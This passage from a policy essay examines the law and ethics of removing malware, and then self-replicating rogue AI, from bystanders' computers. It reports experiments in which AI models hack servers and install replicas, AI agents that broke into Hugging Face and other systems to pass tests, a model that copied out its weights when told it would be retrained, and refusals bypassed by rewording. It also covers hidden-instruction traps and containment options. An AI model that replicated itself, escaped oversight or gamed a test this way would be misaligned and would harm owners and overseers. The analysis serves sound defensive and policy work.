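GMO's case would have supported only a weak plea of necessity if the attackers' servers were abroad. The danger was urgent and expensive, but brokers could cut off access from the affected service, and GMO had already asked them to. On November 6 Takaichi told the responsible minister to consider revising the law, according to *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026). Revising it could give the police wider powers at home, but it can't lower the threshold for necessity in international law.

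### France asks first

A government doesn't have to invoke necessity if the other country agrees. The best example is the PlugX operation. The FBI carried out the American part under US warrants. Each day, infected computers at about 90,000 to 100,000 IP addresses worldwide contacted the server that Sekoia had taken over. Whoever controlled that server could make PlugX delete itself from a computer in Croatia without leaving France.

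Sekoia didn't want to make that decision for other countries, so it proposed "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's authorities would decide whether to have the command sent to computers there. French prosecutors and police started the clean-up in July 2024, with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The first computers they cleaned included some in Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

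By Sekoia's count, 34 countries requested data about their infected machines, 22 were interested in deletion, and 10 went through with it. The campaign reached 5,539 addresses. Some countries may have used the data to warn owners, but because the campaign asked for consent, it evidently missed a large part of the botnet.

French police had moved faster in 2019, when they took over the command server of another worm, Retadup, and used it to make the worm delete itself from about 850,000 computers. Most of the computers were in Latin America, and there is no public sign that France asked those countries beforehand. Nobody seems to have protested, perhaps because the command worked as intended. But under the French defense ministry's paper of that year, Peru would apparently have breached French sovereignty if it had sent the same command to computers in France.

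A government's consent also doesn't mean that the computer's owner has consented. Portugal can waive its objection to a French command, but the owner of the computer that receives it may not know about either country's decision.

### A command server in a hospital

Suppose malware in the control systems of a Japanese power company is controlled through a server in a Portuguese hospital. Hackers have hijacked the server, which the hospital also uses to send laboratory results to its emergency department. Nobody in Japan knows who the hackers are or what the hospital uses the server for.

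Japan can't rely on countermeasures here, because it can't name a responsible state, and even if it could, that state probably wouldn't be Portugal. Portugal hasn't failed in any duty of due diligence, because it has either only just heard of the problem or not heard of it at all.

The Japanese police should therefore call Portugal. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to have a contact point available day and night. If the call works, a hospital technician can move the laboratory results to another machine and disconnect the server within an hour or two, more safely than anyone in Tokyo could.

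If the technician can't be found, Japanese internet providers can still block the server's address, and the power company can disconnect its control systems from the internet. If either measure would protect the grid, entering the server isn't the only way to do so, and the plea of necessity fails. There is then no need to weigh the interests of Japanese electricity customers against those of Portuguese patients.

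Only a much more extreme case would get past this point. Suppose that in three hours, during a snowstorm, the malware will shut down power to a northern region unless the server sends it a signal to wait. Blocking the server would cause the blackout, and the engineers can't remove the malware in time. The danger is grave and imminent, and if all other attempts have failed, entering the server may be the only way to prevent the blackout.

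Japan's case would also depend on what the police do once they are inside the server. Sending the signal changes nothing that the hospital uses, so Japan would have a strong case for that step. But the police may also want to disable the server afterward, so that the hackers can't return and cancel the signal. That would stop laboratory results from reaching the emergency department. Japan could argue that the blackout threatened far more people, and that one hospital isn't an essential interest of Portugal as a whole. Portugal could cite Japan's own 2021 statement, which used medical institutions as an example. Police who didn't know what the server was for would also struggle to show that they had expected the harm to be small. Changing the hackers' password would be better than disabling the server, if it kept them out.

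Under Article 27, a successful plea doesn't settle whether compensation is owed, so Japan might have to pay for damage from a lawful operation, much as the shipowner in Duluth had to pay for damage to the dock. The claim under international law would belong to Portugal, so the hospital would have to persuade the Portuguese government to make it.

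## An AI that copies itself onto other people's computers

The hackers who controlled the Portuguese hospital's server were elsewhere, so they could lose the server and carry on. An AI system could run on the hijacked machine itself. A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of anyone else entitled to stop it. A *replica* is a working copy of an AI on another machine, including its model weights and the software that runs them. In tests, AI systems have broken into computers and installed replicas on them. Nobody has publicly reported an AI doing this outside a test.

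### What a replica needs

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers it learned in training. They sit in ordinary files, so anyone who can read the files can copy them. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, list what else self-replication requires. The AI needs access to the other machine, then has to move the weights and code there and start the program that runs the model. It also has to start a second program, the *harness*, which carries out the model's commands and reports the results back to it, because without a harness the model can only answer questions.

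The copy must also work without the original. A program that relies on a model running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers isn't a replica, because the company can cut it off. Pan and colleagues therefore mainly used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave 32 AI systems access to a second machine and told them to copy themselves. Eleven succeeded, some with models small enough to run on a personal computer.

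Larger models need expensive hardware. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes, and in one experiment it ran on two Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model is roughly ten million times the size of Welchia's file. Copying it takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A transfer of that size would probably look suspicious on a monitored company network, according to experts cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. It would stand out less among machines used for AI work, where large transfers are routine.

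### Palisade's experiment

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) required the AI to break into another computer, which Pan and colleagues' systems didn't have to do. The team works at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, the AI started on one simulated machine, and a second one hosted a website with a security flaw. A prompt told the AI to break into the second machine and install a working copy of a model there, and nobody helped it after that. A run succeeded if the copy answered a test request.

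| Model that broke in | Model it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 |

Claude and GPT copied another model's weights because their own stay on their developers' servers. Opus 4.6 therefore left behind a Qwen model that was much worse at this task than Opus. The models sometimes refused, but this offers little protection because the refusals were inconsistent and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

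Breaking in was often easier than producing a working replica. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working replicas. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29.

The researchers also tried a chain across four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and installed a replica. That replica did the same to the Finnish machine, and the replica there did the same to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. If each step had a 33% chance of success, all three would succeed about once in 28 tries, so one completed chain is weak evidence of how often chains would work. In a stricter version of the simulated test, the AI that set up a replica also had to launch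 it against the next target. This worked in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B.

The targets were easy. Each website had one simple flaw and none of the usual defenses, and it stored the server's login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such chips, but they didn't test this. On the other hand, they didn't tune any model for the task, and Anthropic has built stronger models since Opus 4.6.

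### Worms that use weaker machines

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an AI worm that had to find its own way around an isolated network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, all with common security weaknesses. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run. In three cases it used flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, which it could do because it could read the published warnings.

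Many of these machines couldn't run the model. The worm installed the model on machines with a suitable graphics chip. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a machine that had the model. The copies on weaker machines weren't full replicas, but the worm could still use those machines to attack others.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked at even cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. The pair connected 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion weights across them, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. Each box held a few of the model's layers, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Самореплицирующийся ИИ-червь от Anthropic заразил и использовал умные устройства*. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words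 or parts of words) per second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

In a separate copying test, GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The researchers had made this easier by letting the devices accept commands without a password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the tests left out some security steps. Гоменюк adds that GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B, so the copy was again weaker than the model that made it.

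Saxton quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. They estimated that such models would match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. An AI that spread this way would take days instead of hours to double its number of copies.

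### Whether an AI would do this unprompted

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to copy itself or built it to spread, so the results don't show whether an AI would start copying itself on its own. People worried about that before any model could do the whole job. In 2024 the research group METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which treated AI agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. Some companies' safety policies already covered the ability to self-replicate. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. Both companies made these changes before Palisade published its results.

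UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself. Its RepliBench tests cover obtaining money and computers, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up copies and keeping them running. In 2025 it found that five leading models posed no credible threat of copying themselves yet but were improving rapidly. They could rent cloud servers but struggled with the identity checks that some services require. An AI that can't pass those checks has more reason to hijack a server than to rent one. Because the tests are separate, a high score doesn't prove that a model could do everything in sequence.

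According to Air and colleagues, success in UK AISI's tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers saw attempts in a 2024 experiment after they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents which said that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

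Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put AI systems in charge of a service on a group of computers and told them to keep it available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. The reliable way to do this was to set up a separate copy that the process wouldn't touch. Of the 21 systems, 14 never managed this, and the best managed it in 70% of its trials. This is weak evidence about hijacking, because the systems were following instructions on computers they were allowed to use.

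The closest known cases outside a laboratory are break-ins by AI models during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic has since described four incidents in which its models got into other organizations' systems. In the worst one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

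The owners of those systems were bystanders, but the model wasn't spreading copies of itself. Each run involved a single instance of a model working on a security exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The search covered only Anthropic's own records, so it wouldn't have found a copy of an open-weight model on a hijacked server.

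### What removal takes away

When police clean a relay, the attacker loses a route but can try to hijack another, as the KV Botnet's operators did. Deleting a replica removes part of the attacker itself, so that copy can't plan another break-in, and anything it had learned but not passed on is lost.

If an AI that copies itself is acting on its own, there is nobody to arrest and waiting for attribution would achieve little, which strengthens the argument for aiming at machines. But if a person released it, that person can release it again, so finding them still matters. A replica can also hide behind ordinary relays.

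The other replicas, however, can carry on without the one that police deleted. The FBI could stop Coreflood on hundreds of thousands of PCs because they all checked in at a few domains. A replica with its own weights doesn't have to check in anywhere. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Guan and colleagues' description of a swarm in which different copies retry the machines that resisted earlier attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. Copies of one model probably make similar mistakes, though, so their attempts wouldn't be fully independent.

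Removing a machine disrupts the AI more if other machines depend on it. In Guan and colleagues' design, cleaning one computer with a graphics chip could leave several weaker machines without a model until they found another. Cleaning one of the 15 television boxes would stop the whole model unless another box held the same layers. An AI spread over small devices would affect more bystanders per copy, but defenders might not have to enter every device to stop that copy.

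### How fast removal has to work

Suppose there are $N$ replicas, and each has a chance $s$ of making one new replica in an hour. After an hour there are on average $N(1+s)$. If defenders then remove a fraction $r$ of them, the number left is

$$N(1+s)(1-r)$$

This is smaller than $N$ only if

$$r > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

An hour is a reasonable unit for Palisade's models, since each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, $s = 0.33$, defenders have to remove more than 25% of all replicas every hour to make the total fall. Starting from 1,000 replicas, removing 20% an hour leaves about 4,400 after a day, while removing 30% leaves about 180. With no removal, a single replica becomes more than 900 in a day.

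| Basis for the estimate | $s$ per hour | Share to remove each hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test | 0.81 | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's test | 0.33 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-122B when it also had to launch the replica | 0.06 | 6% |
| Guan and colleagues' worm, averaged over a week | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Small devices, if numbers double every three days | 0.010 | 1.0% |

The 45% figure is the least realistic. Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs, so those copies would spread much more slowly. Opus could keep up its own rate only if someone stole its weights, and copies of Opus would probably need more powerful machines than Palisade's.

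The first three rows also assume that a replica never runs out of targets. Palisade's AI started every run with the name of a vulnerable machine that had the right chips. Air and colleagues doubt that a replica could find such machines easily, because few servers on the internet have those chips. If only one attempt in ten found a suitable target, Qwen3.6-27B's $s$ would fall to 0.033 and the share to remove to about 3%. Growth also slows as replicas fill the vulnerable machines. That probably happened to Guan and colleagues' worm, which had only 33 machines to attack, so its early growth was presumably faster than the weekly average. Removing replicas can ease this limit, because a cleaned machine becomes a target again unless somebody also fixes the flaw.

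Even the slow rates might be too fast for current defenses. Air and colleagues cite Mandiant's finding that organizations typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. If half the replicas survived for 10 days, defenders would be removing about 0.3% an hour, which is below every required rate in the table. Defenders may remove large models faster than this, because a program that takes over a $10,000 chip is easier to notice than a person quietly reading email, but they may be slower to remove replicas from television boxes, which nobody monitors.

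### Who the bystanders would be

If the AI resembled the models Palisade tested, the bystanders would mostly be organizations that own or rent servers with expensive chips, such as universities, AI companies and perhaps hospitals that use AI to read scans. A server with two H100s rents for $5 to $8 an hour, so a replica that occupied the server for a week would use $840 to $1,344 of computing time. Qwen3.5-122B would also fill about three quarters of the chips' memory, so the owner's programs might no longer fit.

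A customer renting a cloud server may be the first to notice a replica on it, when a job fails or the bill goes up. Shutting the server down to stop the replica could harm the customer, its clients and the cloud company.

A worm like Guan and colleagues' can use a weak device while the model runs elsewhere, so home devices could become involved before small models can manage everything alone. If small models improve as Zhou and Freeman expect, home devices could run the model too. The XCPE botnet had over 1.3 million television boxes, enough in theory for more than 85,000 groups of 15. But the boxes were in different homes, so the links between them would probably be slower than in Anthropic's test, and a group could stop working whenever one family unplugged its box.

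## Ways to remove such an AI and what they cost the owners

To stop replicas, defenders can ask the computer's owner for help, get a warrant, cut off a network, release a program that hunts replicas, or try to shut down much of the internet. The speeds below are rough guesses because nobody has publicly reported having to remove a self-copying AI from strangers' computers.

| Response | What defenders must know | Speed | Cost to bystanders |
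|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the owner or cloud company to stop the machine | which machine it is and whom to call | minutes to weeks, depending on who answers | downtime, which the owner can plan for |
| Removal under a warrant | how to recognize a replica and delete it safely | days or weeks to prepare, then hours | little, unless the command breaks something |
| Cutting off a machine or network | where the replicas connect to the internet | minutes, once a provider agrees | everyone behind that connection goes offline |
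| A program that spreads and deletes replicas | how to get into machines and recognize a replica | perhaps hours | intrusion, extra traffic and accidental damage, even on clean machines |
| Wide internet shutdown | almost nothing about individual machines | up to a day, and never complete | nearly everyone loses services |

### Asking whoever runs the machine

A victim can shut out an AI without knowing whose it is, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills that month in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents got onto the internet, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed there, and broke into Hugging Face in search of material that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, two days after the break-in began,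 according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On July 16 it announced that an AI had been responsible but that it didn't know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own models until July 20.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion a week before anyone identified the intruder, which it could do because the machines were its own. It couldn't stop the agents themselves, which were running on OpenAI's computers, and The Decoder reports that login details on four other platforms were also compromised. Striking back might have made things worse, because one agent sent requests through a public service that takes screenshots of web pages. Striking the source of those requests would probably have hit the screenshot company.

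These agents were not replicas, because the models stayed where OpenAI had put them. If a replica were running on a rented server, the cloud company could stop it, as OpenAI eventually stopped these agents. The company controls the hardware, knows who rents it, and can save a copy of the disk for investigators before shutting the server down. The customer loses whatever else was running there, but can contact the cloud company. Households are harder to reach, as the Mirai experiment showed.

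### Warrants and disconnection

Removal under a warrant would work much as it did against the KV Botnet, but agents would have more trouble deciding what to delete. While Coreflood's files had no legitimate use, a replica may run an open-weight model that a university also keeps for its own research. Deleting every copy could destroy legitimate projects, so agents would have to look for the harness, or for a running model that the owner hadn't started.

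A replica might also notice the operation and change its software without waiting for a human operator. Agents would therefore want to clean as many machines as possible at once, which leaves less time to learn from the first failures. Agents also spend weeks testing a command, and during that time the replicas may multiply faster than the operation can later remove them.

An internet provider can cut a machine off much sooner, and without entering it. A replica that has its own weights keeps running, but it can't attack anything outside the local network. Copies like those in Guan and colleagues' worm, which rely on a model on another machine, can no longer plan. Disconnection is easy to reverse, so it is a good first step for a home or an office. It is much more dangerous for a clinic, where the provider may not know what depends on the connection.

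### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice in a much worse case. He assumes the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data center, though he thinks they would be an important part of any response.

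One option is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. One estimate is that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings might protect the data centers anyway, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

The other options include two kinds of AI tool. *Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue AI. They would need to be good at hacking and able to change themselves as the rogue AI fought back, and ideally they would have a kill switch. *Hunter/killer AI* would look for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. It would need the same hacking skills, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and some guarantee that people could keep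 it under control.

Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the pulse or an internet shutdown, and would do less damage to infrastructure. The easiest assumption to grant is that they would have the necessary hacking skills, because the rogue AI would presumably have them already. The hunter would also have more computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to find machines where it could. But he calls both tools highly speculative, because nobody has built either and they might get out of control themselves.

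He most doubts that a hunter can be both effective and controllable. If its makers require it to ask permission before entering each machine, the rogue AI can move on while the hunter waits. If they let it choose its own targets and methods, they may end up with two AIs they can't stop. Even the vermin's kill switch is a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that limits on what models may do won't be enough against attackers who use AI.

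A rogue AI could also turn a hunter against its makers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI security tools on servers whose responses contained hidden instructions, and all 14 types of attack hijacked the tools. A rogue AI could leave similar instructions wherever it expected a hunter to look.

Vermeer says little about the owners of the machines, but both tools would have to run on bystanders' hardware. Vermin would be worse for the owners. A replica might leave some of a server's memory free, but vermin that worked as intended would take the rest. Vermin would also work better if they reached clean machines before the AI did, so they would take over uninfected computers too. Vermeer treats the kill switch as possibly optional, since recovery might be a secondary concern in such a crisis. Without it, an owner's machine would be unusable until somebody wiped it, instead of for, say, a week.

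A hunter could use less of a bystander's memory and bandwidth if its model stayed in a government data center and sent only a small program to each machine, much as Guan and colleagues' worm used weak devices. But the hunter would still have to break into each machine and choose what to delete, and its scanning could clog networks, as Welchia's did. It would also stop working if anyone shut down the internet.

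### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to do that. The first uses the system through which networks exchange routes for internet traffic. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to gain control of nearly all of these companies at the same time, and many are foreign.

The second targets the domain name system. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which makes the system the more practical target. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the addresses it needs and work without domain names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

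The third way is to disconnect the cables. One count found more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and there are over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but that a complete disconnection is physically impossible in the time available because too many private links and satellites would remain.

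An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, because every replica with its own weights would still be running when the connection came back. The shutdown would be justified only if people used the time to clean machines, which they would have to organize without the internet. Vermeer suggests using AI tools first and a shutdown afterward, which would at least give a hunter time to spread.

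Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm to bystanders, because hospitals, payment systems, traffic control and power companies all use it. The shutdown couldn't spare people who depend on a particular connection, because it is meant to work without anyone knowing where the AI's replicas are.

### Turning the AI against its own machine

A defender might also trick the AI into letting them into the hijacked computer. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a defense called Mantis, which sets up fake, vulnerable services. When an attacking AI breaks into one, the reply contains hidden instructions meant for the AI. In the passive mode, these send it through endless worthless files. In the active mode, they trick it into giving the defender control of the machine it is working from. Mantis achieved its goal in about 95% of tests, and the attackers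 succeeded in less than 3%. The AI models were from 2024 and the targets were very easy, so the results may not hold for current models.

In the active mode, the defender doesn't have to trace an attack back through each relay, which has been a problem for hack-backs since Cliff Stoll, because the AI makes the connection from wherever it is running commands. Against a human criminal, that machine could well be the criminal's own computer, and the experiments treat it as the attacker's. A rogue AI may not have a machine of its own, in which case the connection would come from another bystander's server, or perhaps from a weak device that holds only the harness while the model runs somewhere else.

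The owner of that server hasn't agreed to let the defender in. An AI that runs a command on the hijacked server can't give that permission, just as a burglar who opens a window can't give the neighbors permission to enter. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a private defender who used this access to read files or delete the replica would probably be in the same position as one who had guessed the password.

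The passive mode stays on the defender's own network, so it raises far fewer legal problems, but it can still harm bystanders. It is designed to waste the attacker's computing power, which in this case belongs to someone else. If the replica would have used the server all day anyway, the owner loses little. If it is using a stolen account that is charged for each request, the maze increases the account holder's bill.

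Later work has mostly moved away from counterattack. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that models increasingly resist hidden instructions, and that methods like the active mode aren't generally usable because they can count as hacking back. Its traps identify the attacker's software by how it behaves, and picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. This doesn't reveal who released the AI, but it could tell investigators what to look for on a hijacked server. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes feeding the attacking AI false leads to waste its budget, and *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring it into an isolated decoy. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies compare such traps with an equally well-protected system that has none, so it isn't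 yet clear how much they add to ordinary security.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A government with good tools might still delay using them until it knew whom to blame. In 2025 RAND ran four two-hour exercises in which about 50 people, including current and former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

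In the first half, the players' goals depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly prepare to fight China while sharing its network data with it, so the players asked for much faster attribution.

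They also listed "no-regret" options, responses that made sense whoever was behind the attack: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Diplomacy and military threats require knowing who is responsible, but these options are all aimed at machines, so the exercises support the argument that disruption can begin before attribution.

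"No-regret" is a misleading name from a bystander's point of view, because isolating a data center stops every customer's work there, and some of those customers may be hospitals. The players wanted to know which systems were most at risk, how to unplug them and what the side effects would be, and they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. In two exercises they also discussed what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous devices, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

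The exercises are good evidence of what officials would argue about, but not of what would work. The AI in the scenario was far more dangerous than any replica in a published test, and the players faced no real consequences for their decisions.

### Which laws would fit

The August 2026 memorandum would be a poor basis for acting against an AI that nobody controls, because its program covers only foreign criminal groups. A criminal group normally consists of people, even if a thousand replicas might be a group in the everyday sense, and an AI that escaped from a laboratory in California isn't obviously foreign. The memorandum's presumption that a group is independent of any government doesn't help, because officials must first establish that there is a group.

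If a foreign gang released the AI, the program could treat the replicas as the gang's tools, at least while the gang was still using them. The argument for doing so is weaker if the gang has lost control of the AI and also wants it stopped. The White House memorandum requires participating companies to report an imminent cyberattack on critical infrastructure as soon as they discover it, whoever is behind it. So a company might have to warn the government about a rogue AI that the program couldn't authorize the company to attack.

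A Rule 41 warrant fits better because it applies to the machines and doesn't require a named suspect. But it still requires an investigation of a computer crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and if an AI copied itself by accident, there may be no such person. This would rarely matter early on, since investigators could reasonably suspect that somebody had released the AI deliberately. But if its developer then explained that nobody had meant it to happen, the government could have a weaker case for a warrant, even though it would know more about the danger. Congress could fix this by allowing such warrants whenever software has damaged computers without authorization, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

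American police can often search without a warrant if waiting would endanger lives. This emergency exception might cover a server that was about to shut down a power grid, but it would be hard to apply to thousands of machines over several weeks.

For machines abroad, necessity is again a better legal justification than countermeasures. It requires a grave and imminent peril, which could include an AI about to cause a blackout but not one quietly using a university's chips. The US might also be unable to plead necessity if an American company's model had escaped after the government ignored warnings about it, since other countries could argue that the US had contributed to the danger.

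Necessity almost certainly couldn't justify a worldwide shutdown, because cutting other countries off from the internet would seriously impair their essential interests. The US would need to get other governments' consent beforehand.

### How much harm a catastrophe would justify

Most people who object to harming innocent bystanders allow some exceptions. Even Robert Nozick, who defended individual rights very strictly, left open whether violating them could be justified to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". *Threshold deontology* is the view that it can be justified when the harm avoided is large enough. On this view, a government may not break a clinic's router to save a company more money than the router is worth, but it may do so to save a million people. Defenders of the view have trouble saying where the threshold is, but a danger to millions would exceed almost any threshold they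 might choose.

Suppose a spreading AI has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people, which is 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose also that an internet shutdown would reduce that danger by a tenth, but would kill 50 people who couldn't reach an ambulance or get treatment. The shutdown would save 100 lives on average, twice as many as it would take, so it looks justified. If the AI's chance of killing those people were only 0.1%, the shutdown would save 10 lives on average and still kill 50, so it would no longer look justified.

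Suppose that isolating the networks where defenders have found replicas would reduce the danger by 8% and kill one person. That would save 80 people on average. The shutdown would save 20 more but kill 49 more, so it is wrong even at a 1% chance. A catastrophic danger can justify much more harm to bystanders than a theft can, but each harsher step must still do enough extra good to justify the extra harm.

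The numbers also make it easy to miss how often the government would be wrong. If it acted on a 1% chance, it would shut down the internet needlessly 99 times for every time the danger was real. The arithmetic still favors this, but no public would put up with it. After two or three false alarms, companies would stop obeying and owners would stop reporting strange programs on their servers. Defenders need those reports to find replicas, so losing the public's trust could lead to more deaths than the shutdowns prevented.

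Failing to act on a real alarm is also dangerous. On June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents, which were using an internal service to pass messages and move around the network, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. By July 4 the agents had overloaded the service and knocked it offline. Stopping the test would have delayed OpenAI's work somewhat and harmed no bystander. A response that does little damage and is easy to reverse should require much less evidence than one that could kill people.

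There is no agreed standard for how much evidence each response should require. Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose warning levels from 0 to 5 (*AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). At level 4, incidents are widespread and do measurable harm. At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed and few ways remain to contain the AI. A government that waited for level 5 before taking drastic measures would probably be too late, but at level 4 milder measures might still be enough.

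A replica of the AI that had read about its opponents' rules could move to hospital servers because defenders would hesitate to strike there. Promising never to touch hospitals would give it a safe place to hide, but striking them would harm patients for a choice the AI made. The patients are innocent shields, in Nozick's sense, and only a very serious danger could justify killing them. It would be better to make sure that a hospital can lose a server without anyone being hurt.

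Emergency measures may also outlast the emergency. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argued that Britain's bombing of German cities might have been defensible while a Nazi victory seemed imminent, but that it continued long after that. A hunter program could also continue too long, because officials could always say that a few replicas might be left, which would be hard to disprove.

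### Agreements with owners

Many of these problems would be smaller if owners had agreed in advance to what defenders could do. Cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a server that is attacking others. An emergency agreement could go further by listing what depends on the machine, whom to call at night, which measures the owner accepts and for how long. A hospital might let defenders disconnect its scan-reading server after a phone call if a spare was running, but not delete anything. A university might let them stop every program on its chips at once.

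Such an agreement would also solve the main problem under American law, because the owner's consent makes the access authorized. It would help less abroad, where governments would also need agreements with each other. Vermeer argues that if countries and companies prepared together before a crisis, they could respond quickly in many places instead of relying on one drastic action by the United States.

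As long as capable replicas need expensive chips, most of the useful agreements with owners would be with cloud companies, universities and other organizations that have technical staff. If smaller models become good enough to spread on their own, defenders would need the consent of millions of households. A manufacturer could put a shutdown switch in every device and mention it in the terms of use, but few buyers would read them. Anyone who found a way to use the switch could also turn off all the devices at once. Players in two of RAND's exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about such switches.

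Agreements could settle compensation too. Without them, American owners might get nothing, because the rule for public emergencies is harsher on owners. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), California's highest court held that an official who had blown up a house to stop a fire in San Francisco didn't have to pay its owner. The shipowner in Duluth had to pay for the dock, but the crew there were protecting their employer's ship, while the official was protecting the whole city.

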